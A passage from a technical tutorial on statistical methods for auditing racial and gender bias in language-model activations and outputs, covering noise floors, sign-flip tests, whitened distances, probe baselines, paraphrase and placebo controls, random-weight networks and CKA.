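The average length of the difference vectors includes movement in any direction. If the vectors are averaged before the length is taken, opposite movements cancel out and only movement in a shared direction remains. For example, if one prompt pair has the difference (3, 0) and another has (−3, 0), the average length is 3 and the length of the average is 0.

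The length of the average never quite reaches 0 in practice. Its square is

(1/*N*²) [Σ ‖*d*ᵢ‖² + Σ *d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ], with the last sum over all *i* ≠ *j*

If the differences are independent with mean zero, the dot products between differences from different pairs average to zero. The squared length of the average difference is then about *s*²/*N*, where *s* is the typical length of one difference, so its length is about *s*/√*N*. For 1,500 pairs, this is about 1/39 of *s*, so individual differences of length 100 give a noise floor of 2.6.

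The square of a real shift's length adds to the square of the floor. With the same noise, a true shared shift of length 2 produces an average of about √(2² + 2.6²) = 3.3, which overstates the shift by more than 60% and is hard to tell from the floor of 2.6 by eye.

The mortgage study reused 15 names per side, so its floor for name-specific effects is much higher, at 26% of *s*. Its average difference of 1,200 would be strong evidence of a common shift if the particular names typically made a pair differ by 1,500, but unremarkable if they made it differ by 4,600.

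Neuroscientists face the same bias when they compare patterns of brain activity, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes their solution. They split the data into two independent parts, compute the average difference in each, and take the dot product of the two averages. The noise in the two parts is unrelated, so it adds nothing on average, and the dot product is an unbiased estimate of the squared length of the true shift. A negative estimate means there is no evidence of a shared shift in the data. In a name audit, the two parts should have no names in common.

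Even a clear average difference can misdescribe many of the pairs behind it, so it also helps to check how many pairs follow it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this agreement as the cosine between each difference vector and the average of them all. Even unrelated vectors score above 0, because each one is part of the average. With vectors of equal length, the score is about 0.026 for 1,500 vectors and 0.26 for 15. Braun computed the score for 36 datasets on the behaviour of AI assistants, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, and then steered the model with the average difference. Steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that average differences moved the model's answers the intended way overall, but the wrong way in 29–43% of individual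 cases, depending on the wording of the training prompts.

### The sign-flip test

The noise floor is the length to expect from chance. The sign-flip test gives the whole null distribution, the range of lengths that chance would produce. If the two groups of names were interchangeable, each difference *d*ᵢ could just as easily have come out as −*d*ᵢ. So the auditor

1. computes the length of the average difference;
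2. flips the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half and recomputes the length;
3. repeats the flipping, say 10,000 times;
4. computes *p* = (1 + the number of flipped averages at least as long as the real one) / (1 + 10,000).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this kind of test throughout and explains that the added 1s count the real arrangement among those that chance could have produced. Without them, *p* could be 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

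Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose average has length 1. There are eight ways to assign the signs. Flipping one or two of them shortens the average to 0.47 or less, and only flipping none or all three gives length 1, so *p* = 2/8 = 0.25. The pairs clearly agree, but three pairs can't produce a smaller value. In general, the smallest possible value with N pairs is 2/2ᴺ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) notes this limit in a proof that the test, which dates from Ronald Fisher's work in 1935, keeps its stated error rate with any number of differences.

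The proof requires that flipping the signs of any subset of the differences give an equally likely set of differences, and repeated names break this condition. If Lakisha's name pushes the activations one way in all of its 100 pairs, those pairs provide only one independent observation. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* documents the resulting excess of false positives in a different setting, the comparison of models on overlapping splits of the same data.

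The remedy is to flip in blocks. If the names always come in the same 15 couples, the auditor flips all the pairs that use the same couple together, and *p* can still go as low as 0.00006. If the names mix freely and each appears on comparable applications, the auditor can average the activations for each name and compare the real division of the 30 names with random divisions. Even then, a significant result shows only that the two sets of names differ in a consistent direction, which the number of tokens in the names could also produce.

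### Whitened distance

Euclidean distance treats a unit of movement the same in every direction, although activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Whitened distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, measures movement in units of the normal variation along each direction:

*s*_M = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A shift of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 50 counts as 0.1, and a shift of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 10. This scaling stops the rogue dimensions from dominating, and it also handles dominant directions spread over many coordinates, which standardizing each coordinate can miss.

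For counterfactual pairs, the auditor can compute Σ from the activations or from the difference vectors. Using the difference vectors is usually more sensitive, because details that vary between applications, such as credit score and income, largely cancel within each pair.

The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, with 3,840 dimensions, it has about 7.4 million distinct entries. The ordinary estimate has no inverse when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, so 1,500 pairs are too few. Shrinkage blends the estimate with a simpler matrix, typically one with equal variances and no correlations, so that the result always has an inverse.

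Shrinkage doesn't remove the upward bias. *Representational models* explains that an ordinary distance squares and sums the noise terms, so they can only increase it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, generated 300 samples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the groups, and the plain estimate of the whitened distance was 3.24. Their cross-fitted version, which takes Δ from two separate halves of the data as in the dot-product method above, gave 0.50. A published whitened distance from a few hundred prompts means little unless the researchers corrected it in this way.

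### Probes and two-sample tests

The usual score for a probe is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, the best possible probe has

AUC = Φ(*s*_M / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spurious distance of 3.24 would correspond to an AUC of 0.99. At a distance of 4 the AUC is already above 0.997, so it can hardly distinguish any larger distances.

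Counterfactual prompts are usually well beyond that point. Hai and Li trained probes on pairs of sentences that differed in a phrase such as "White person" or "Black person", using six models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). The AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations, but the cross-fitted distances ranged from 8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B to 40 for age in GPT-2 XL. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models. A probe's score therefore depends heavily on the texts the auditor chose. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, a neuroscience study, used cross-validated whitened distances because its classifiers identified fingers from brain activity with nearly 100% accuracy.

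A probe can also serve as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of vectors could come from the same distribution. If they do, the AUC on new data should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 *n*₁*n*₂)]

for groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂. With 150 in each group, that is 0.033. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) widened the spread by 17–31%. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%. They therefore multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which means that 300 activations need an AUC above about 0.58 to count as a detection.

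Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It uses a similarity function *k*, often exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), and compares similarity within the groups to similarity between them:

MMD² = average *k* within group 1 + average *k* within group 2 − 2 × average *k* between groups

If *k* is the dot product, this reduces to the squared distance between the two group averages. The exponential version also responds to differences in spread or shape, though its sensitivity depends on the width σ. Swapping labels at random within each pair gives the null distribution. MMD isn't ideal for counterfactual pairs because the score doesn't depend on which activations are paired, so differences between applications can hide a small effect of the name.

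### What the words alone reveal

A probe is nearly guaranteed to reach high accuracy when the two sets of prompts contain different words. In a name audit, every prompt in one set includes Emily or another White-associated name and no prompt in the other set does, so a program that only looks for those names would be right every time. A probe therefore needs to be compared with a surface baseline, which is a classifier trained for the same task on the text alone.

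The most common baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each prompt and ignores their order. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits one to the same data splits as its probe, and also tries word pairs, short strings of characters and prompt length. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds surface statistics such as punctuation, and a probe on the averaged token vectors before they enter the first layer. These baselines can be very strong. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers using only word patterns reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

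In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compared prompts that could trigger a cognitive bias with control prompts that had an added instruction to think carefully and objectively. Their probe was over 99% accurate, but it was only detecting the added instruction. They then rewrote the prompts so that both versions had an instruction of the same form, one encouraging the mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and accuracy was still 94% to nearly 100%. This comparison is fairer, but the two instructions still use different fixed phrases, so a bag-of-words classifier might do just as well.

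A better test uses prompts whose wording reveals less about which class they belong to. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) used 903 synthetic prompts asking for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Each prompt mentioned a demographic attribute, either as an administrative detail or subtly presented as relevant to the decision. The study trained classifiers on prompts from one generator and tested them on prompts from another. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for bag-of-words classifiers and 0.71–0.72 for classifiers using general-purpose sentence vectors.

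The probe ranked 7% of the mixed pairs wrongly, while a classifier using word counts ranked 18% wrongly. Most of the signal was therefore available from the vocabulary. The activations contained more, but how much more is uncertain because a text-only classifier that used word order might close part of the gap. The result concerns how a prompt presents an attribute and doesn't establish that the model treats one group worse.

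*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes identified which kind of capability a request needed in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for classifiers using word sequences or sentence vectors.

When counterfactual prompts differ in a name, a bag-of-words classifier can already tell them apart perfectly, so no probe can beat it. Testing on names absent from the training data avoids this problem, because a bag-of-words classifier has learned nothing about those names and falls to chance. A classifier that uses strings of characters might still exploit spelling. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses another helpful control, which gives each word a random label and retrains the probe. If a probe can learn random groups for 30 names as easily as their real groups, it may only be memorizing names.

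Researchers can also examine what a probe has learned. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes to identify which of four racial or ethnic groups a toxic statement was about, with about 75% accuracy. Many of the vocabulary words closest to the learned directions were names of the groups, such as "Asian" and "Black", so the probes may largely have been recovering words from the statements.

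Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, provide stronger evidence that models represent more than the words in a prompt. They trained probes on 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their own gender, race and class. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 across four models, as expected with such explicit wording. They then applied the same probes to messages that gave only a name. A word counter trained on statements like "I'm White" would have no basis for classifying a surname, but in Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter French model, the probes predicted the race most associated with a surname in US census data with an AUC of 0.984, and the gender associated with a first name with an AUC of 0.989.

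Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also added the race direction to the activations while the model guessed where a user's parents came from, and its answers shifted between Nigeria and France. So the direction can influence at least some answers, though this question was closely related to race. In a separate experiment, the OpenAI model GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. That experiment recorded only the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether they depended on the directions the probes had found.

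## Choosing a baseline for the size of a difference

Any edit to a prompt changes the activations after it, so a nonzero distance between the activations for the two prompts in a counterfactual pair is weak evidence that the model is responding to race.

A difference that grows with depth isn't very informative either. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as asking about a story's emotion instead of its topic. On their scale, the change in the final token's activations rose almost steadily from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. This pattern held in every model and task they tried, though changing an instruction is a much bigger edit than changing a name.

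A distance is evidence about race only when compared with the distance another edit produces, and the choice of that edit determines what the comparison can show.

### Why one edit is several treatments

The term "compound treatment," which Yang and colleagues apply to prompt edits, comes from causal inference. In that field, a variable has a well-defined effect only if every way of setting it to a given value has the same result, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. An auditor can change a patient's gender in a prompt by swapping the pronouns, replacing "male" with "female," or changing the name. If the model responds differently to these edits, gender has no single effect to measure.

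Changing a name is especially likely to change several things at once. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can combine ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. The way the auditor asks for the answer also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

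Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from the causal inference literature. The first is to narrow the edit until the remaining variation in wording no longer matters, which is hard to do with names. The second is to vary the wording and check that the effect is stable. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this with 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and reports how the results change when it drops each name in turn. Yang and colleagues choose the third, which is to accept an average effect over the particular wordings used and test whether it exceeds a baseline, the effect of harmless edits.

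### Five baselines and what each can show

| Baseline | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only the random sampling of the answer | Does the edit change answers more than rerunning the same prompt does? |
| Fixed irrelevant sentence | One sentence, the same for every prompt | Does the edit matter more than a small addition of any kind? |
| Matched paraphrase | The same share of tokens, with the meaning kept | Does the edit matter more than a rewording of equal size? |
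| Placebo swap | The name, but not the group it suggests | Does the change of group matter more than a change of name? |
| Random weights | The network, with the prompts kept | Does the difference depend on what the model learned? |

All of these differ from the random-pair baseline, which gives the score for unrelated texts. There are two further controls, shuffled pairs for CKA and random vectors for steering, and each is specific to the method it calibrates.

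Repeated runs are useful for sampled answers and reasoning traces but not for activations, because the activations on a fixed prompt don't vary. A fixed sentence is easy to use, but its size stays the same whether the edit under study changes one token or a hundred. A paraphrase can match the size of the edit. For example, when the edit changes one token of a 58-token patient description, Yang and colleagues replace "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense."

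A placebo swap is the closest match for a name audit. Replacing Emily with Anne keeps the name's position and grammatical role, and often its number of tokens. Unlike a paraphrase, it also changes who the applicant is. But some attributes have no natural placebo. If the edit replaces "male" with "female," a placebo would have to both change the patient's gender and keep it the same, which is impossible.

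### The paired test

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues make two edited versions, one with the targeted edit and one with the benign edit. They then compute

Δ = *d*(original, targeted edit) − *d*(original, benign edit)

where *d* measures how far the model's output moved. If the attribute has no special effect, Δ should average zero or less. A one-sided paired *t*-test checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing the two distances removes much of the variation between prompts, since a borderline case tends to react strongly to both edits.

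The simplest output measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes. It misses every change that leaves the decision the same. Two other measures compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit (*P*) and after it (*Q*). The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log [*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)], summed over the answers *k*

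KL has no upper limit, and it changes if *P* and *Q* trade places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the decision is still yes, so the change does not count as a flip, but the JSD is 0.021.

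Yang and colleagues also measure agreement between the decisions before and after the edit, using mutual information and the phi coefficient. Like the flip rate, these depend only on the final decisions. In simulations with known effects, JSD and KL reliably detected moderate effects, while the three decision-based measures often did little better than chance. The test's false-positive rate averaged 4.3%, close to the intended 5%.

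### Gender swaps and paraphrases in medical questions

The first experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence to alter a matching share of tokens changed the answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, an auditor could have reported that the model changes one diagnosis in seven because of the patient's gender.

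A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). The larger model was less sensitive to both edits, but it did show a small effect of gender beyond that of rewording.

A baseline paraphrase needs to match the size of the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% to 60% of tokens changed, and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model triage questions about them. As more tokens changed, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. It stayed flat on a third question, about tests and referrals, because the model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases. Comparing a one-word swap with a paraphrase that rewrites a fifth of the prompt would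 therefore make the swap look harmless.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions more than they influence human experts' decisions. It contains four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think," and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They tested each edit on three triage questions with five measures and two Llama models, for a total of 120 tests. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests in a group, here 12.

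Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant against the matched paraphrase, all for colourful language in the smaller model. When the baseline was instead a fixed added sentence ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), the gender edits still had no significant effects, but both style edits had several. The style edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the description contained, so comparing them with a single added sentence mostly measured their size.

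The matching was imperfect. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. For edits that changed more than 20% of tokens, only 22% did, and the rest changed too few tokens. This shortfall makes the baseline easier to exceed, so it strengthens the null results for style and slightly weakens the positive one.

Using repeated runs as the baseline would have led to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers for every prompt and tested whether the effect in each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded sampling noise. Fourteen did, including gender swaps on two questions in the larger model. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the difference in results. Still,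 an effect that exceeds sampling noise may be only the model's usual response to rewording.

The positive control shows that the paraphrase baseline is not too strict to detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked whether the patient was male, the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase's by 84 percentage points in the smaller model and 96 in the larger. In the negative control, which added a year to the patient's age, only KL in the smaller model crossed the 5% threshold, at *p* = 0.046. With five measures, one marginal result is unsurprising.

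### Applying the test to activations

Yang and colleagues tested only outputs, so using their method on activations is an extension. The formula needs no change, since *d* can be the relative distance between two activations at a fixed layer and token. The table gives invented distances for five mortgage applications, as percentages of the activations' length:

| Application | Race-associated name swap | Matched paraphrase | Δ |
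|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the standard error of their mean is 0.27/√5 = 0.12. The *t*-statistic is 0.10/0.12, or about 0.8, which gives a one-sided *p* of 0.23. The name swap moved the activations by 1.3%, but a paraphrase moved them almost as far, and five applications are too few to establish that the gap is real.

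With 500 independent applications and the same mean and spread, *t* would be about 8 and the result would be highly significant, but the name swap would still move the activations only a twelfth further than the paraphrase does. An auditor should report that ratio along with the *p*-value. If the same names recur across applications, the auditor should also average Δ within each pair of names before computing *t*.

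Matching the number of changed tokens may work less well for activations than for outputs. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared questions with paraphrases and with similarly worded questions about a different entity. The paraphrases were closer to the originals in the model's hidden space, even though their average word overlap with the originals was lower (0.51, versus 0.61 for the questions about a different entity). A name swap also introduces a different entity, because it changes who the applicant is. It could therefore change activations more than a matched paraphrase does, even if the model ignored race completely, and only a placebo swap controls for that.

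A single paraphrase per prompt is also a small sample. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) measured distances between paraphrases at layer 20 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The paraphrase on which the model did worst was usually further from the original than two paraphrases were from each other, and greater distances were associated with larger drops in performance. An auditor could reduce the effect of such outliers by averaging *d* over several paraphrases of each application.

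### Placebo swaps in vector comparisons

The studies closest to this test compare vectors under placebo swaps. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their mortgage analysis with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the average difference vector was much shorter, both in raw length and relative to the activations. This is good evidence that the shift between White-associated and Black-associated names has a consistent direction. It does not show that a swap across groups moves the activations for a given application further than a swap within a group. Showing that would require comparing the average lengths of the individual differences. Their study has no paraphrase baseline.

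*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of individual swaps on rankings rather than distances. It studies four embedding models, which turn each résumé and job advertisement into a vector and rank résumés by cosine similarity to the advertisement. Its measure, exclusion, is the share of top-ranked résumés that drop out of the top group after an edit. Changing a name to suggest a different race or gender excluded nearly half of the top five on average. But swapping names within the same group, matched for how often they occur in a large text collection, had very similar effects. Edits unrelated to names also changed the rankings, and for one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces excluded 73% of the top five.

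The choice of placebo can decide whether a difference looks large. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) studied a version of ColBERTv2, a search model that keeps a vector for every token and scores a document by how well its tokens match those of the query. Swapping the name in a professional profile changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 1.5% for changing a numeral and 13.7% for substituting an invented string of letters. The name swap therefore looks very influential compared with the numeral change but unremarkable compared with the invented string. Each condition used only five swaps, and Kong warns that the edits were only partly matched.

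Some demographic edits do have a larger effect than their placebo. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White," "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same point in otherwise identical inputs for five models. The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black," but fell by 0.008 with "standing." Inserting an extra word can't explain a gap that large if "standing" is a fair substitute for the other two.

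### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

One objection is that paraphrases can change the meaning of a prompt. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) points out that the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the meaning changes. For example, replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a request about the behaviour of cats changes only one word but makes it a different question. In a clinical description, a slight rewording can make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. Yang and colleagues accept this, and note that it makes their test conservative, because the effect of the targeted edit has to exceed a baseline that already includes the effects of any paraphrases that change the meaning.

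Failing to beat the baseline therefore doesn't show that the attribute has no effect. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 patient descriptions, too few to detect a small effect reliably. In the invented mortgage example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of Δ runs from about −0.24 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with a name swap that moves the activations over a third further than a paraphrase does. To claim no meaningful difference, an auditor would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval falls below it. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes in generated children's stories, found no significant difference between swapping gender-related activations and adding random changes of the same size. It states that this result establishes neither equivalence nor the absence of bias.

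There is also the practical objection that a patient whose diagnosis changes with a pronoun is no better off if a paraphrase could have changed it too. Seshadri and colleagues similarly argue that a system's discriminatory impact is the same even if the system is generally brittle. The baseline does not make a changed decision acceptable, but it helps identify the cause and therefore the appropriate repair.

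For bias audits, the strongest objection is that comparing only the sizes of changes ignores their direction. Discrimination is a tendency to treat one group worse, and this tendency can be small compared with the random movement that any edit causes. Suppose every paraphrase moves a model's score up or down by 3 at random, with equal probability, and a gender swap does the same but also lowers the score by 0.5. The gender swap then changes the score by +2.5 or −3.5, equally often. The average size of the change is 3 for both edits, so an unsigned comparison shows no difference. But the average signed change is 0 for the paraphrases and −0.5 for the gender swaps.

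The same thing happens with distances between activations. If the random movement has length 3, and the consistent shift has length 0.5 and is at right angles to it, the total distance is √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04. The shift adds just over 1% to the distance, even though it affects every woman in the data the same way.

### Measuring a consistent direction

Yang and colleagues handle direction with a signed regression:

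Δ*y*ᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δ*y*ᵢ is the model's score after the targeted edit minus its score after the benign edit, *d*ᵢ is now +1 for a swap in one direction and −1 for a swap in the other, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β estimates how far the swap moves the score, and its sign gives the direction.

Using swaps in both directions also cancels any effect the two directions share, such as that of awkward wording. With equal numbers of each, β is half the difference between the average Δ*y* for the two directions. Suppose the targeted edits raise the score by 0.3 because they make the text more awkward, and that the change in gender lowers it by 0.5 in swaps to female and raises it by 0.5 in swaps to male. The average Δ*y* is then −0.2 for swaps to female and +0.8 for swaps to male, so β is (−0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.5.

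They applied this to 4,472 biographies of male and female professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each person as a professor or a nurse. The outcome measured was the log-odds of "professor," which is the model's score for that answer minus its score for "nurse." Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds by 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter one. A change of −0.5 cuts the odds of "professor" by about 40%, and chance could not plausibly explain it.

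The same effect was tiny when measured by changes in the models' decisions. The gender swap raised the larger model's flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. Log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed which answer was more likely. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate in the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, but the regression still showed a shift of −0.55.

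The direction of a swap also matters. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, swaps within a group changed the rankings about as much as swaps between groups, but mistral-embed excluded 63% of the top five résumés when a male name became female and 28% when a female name became male. General brittleness would not explain this difference.

The results on DiscrimEval need the same caution. The benchmark describes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, and varies their stated gender, race and age. Yang and colleagues compared 14 alternative profiles with a White, 60-year-old man in 70 scenarios. None of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model. Yet in the larger model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yang and colleagues tested only the size of the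 changes. They did not run the signed regression, because every contrast started from the same reference profile and none went in the opposite direction. The results therefore leave open whether the demographic edits changed the answers more consistently than paraphrases did.

Paraphrases can also shift a model's output in a consistent direction, so a consistent direction does not prove an attribute effect either. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, an earlier study of racial bias in pain treatment, with GPT-2 Large. Of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, 5 showed a significant difference in the probability of denying treatment. Paraphrases shifted that probability significantly in all 28 of their comparisons before correction for multiple testing, and in 18 after it. The test was signed, so the paraphrases must have shifted the probability in a consistent direction. One possible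 reason is that a single model wrote them all in a similar style. Signed effects therefore need a baseline just as unsigned effects do, and that baseline should be signed too.

Yang and colleagues applied the regression to Q-Pain, comparing Black and Asian patients with White patients in three models, and only 1 of 12 results was significant. That result came from GPT-2 Large with the fixed sentence as the baseline, and it was no longer significant with the matched paraphrase as the baseline. With just 50 patient descriptions, the null results can't rule out a small racial effect.

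To use a signed measure on activations, an auditor first has to turn each activation into a single number. The auditor can, for example, estimate the race direction from some of the names, then take the dot product of that direction with the activations for the remaining names. A swap to a Black-associated name should raise this number, a swap back should lower it, and paraphrases and placebo swaps should leave it unchanged on average. In the mortgage data, neither name in a pair is the original, so the average signed difference and the sign-flip test serve the same purpose without a regression.

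### Networks with random weights

All the baselines so far change the prompt. Another approach keeps the prompts and changes the network, to test whether the measurement depends on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

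A layer-by-layer audit can produce false positives in the same way. If an auditor tests the 48 layers of Gemma-3-12B-IT separately at the 5% level and there is no effect, 2.4 layers will test as significant on average.

Correcting for multiple tests isn't always enough, because a network with random weights still carries information about its input. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT with random weights, and the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. Different words start as different vectors, and random layers transform those vectors without erasing the differences. In a name audit, Emily and Lakisha would produce different activations even in an untrained network.

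Their test has four steps:

1. Compute a statistic *T* on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights and repeat the entire analysis, including training the probe.
3. Do this *B* times.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of random networks with *T* at least as high as the trained model's) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below 0.05. The formula is the same as in the sign-flip test, but this test randomizes the network instead of the pairing.

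The test removed some findings and shrank others. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Méloux and colleagues caution that the other layers may still contain this information. The test measures what training added, and much of the information is available from the words themselves.

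In their third example, they used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on the place names. For the baseline, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. Training had therefore added geographic information to the layers, but much of the information the probe detected was already in the token vectors.

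Randomizing only the layers and keeping the trained token vectors suits a name audit, because the vectors for names may already reflect racial associations. This baseline tests whether the layers add to what those vectors contain, while randomizing the whole network tests whether the divergence depends on training at all. Activations in random and trained networks can have very different lengths, so the statistic should be a relative distance or a probe's accuracy on unseen names.

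Rotating the activations at random, one of the randomizations that Méloux and colleagues list, does not work for measuring divergence. It takes little compute because it needs no new network, but applying the same rotation to both prompts' activations leaves every Euclidean distance and cosine unchanged. Each random draw would therefore reproduce the observed score, and *p* would always be 1.

A trained model could pass the random-network test because it has learned to represent names in detail, including differences between Emily and Anne. Even if it separates Emily from Lakisha more strongly than random networks do, an auditor would still need placebo swaps to attribute the difference to race.

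## Measures that compare whole sets of activations

Changing the applicant's name can move the activations in different directions for different applications. Suppose credit score has only half its usual effect on the activations when the applicant has a Black-associated name. The activations for strong and weak applications then move towards the average from opposite sides. Their difference vectors cancel, so the average difference vector can be close to zero even though the model distinguishes less between good and bad credit.

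To detect this, an auditor has to check whether the model arranges the applications in the same way under both sets of names, rather than measure how far one application moved. Measures of this kind compare two matrices of activations, one for each set of names, and return a single score.

### Linear CKA step by step

The most common of these measures is the linear version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted for neural networks. CKA never subtracts one version's activations from the other's. It measures how similar the prompts are to each other within each version, then compares the two patterns. For *n* prompts, the auditor

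1. stacks the activations for the first version as the rows of a matrix *X*, and those for the second as the rows of *Y*;
2. takes the inner product (another name for the dot product) of every pair of rows, which gives one *n* × *n* matrix for each version;
3. centers each matrix by subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column from every entry and adding back the overall mean, and calls the results *K* and *L*;
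4. multiplies the matching entries of *K* and *L*, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two matrices.

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

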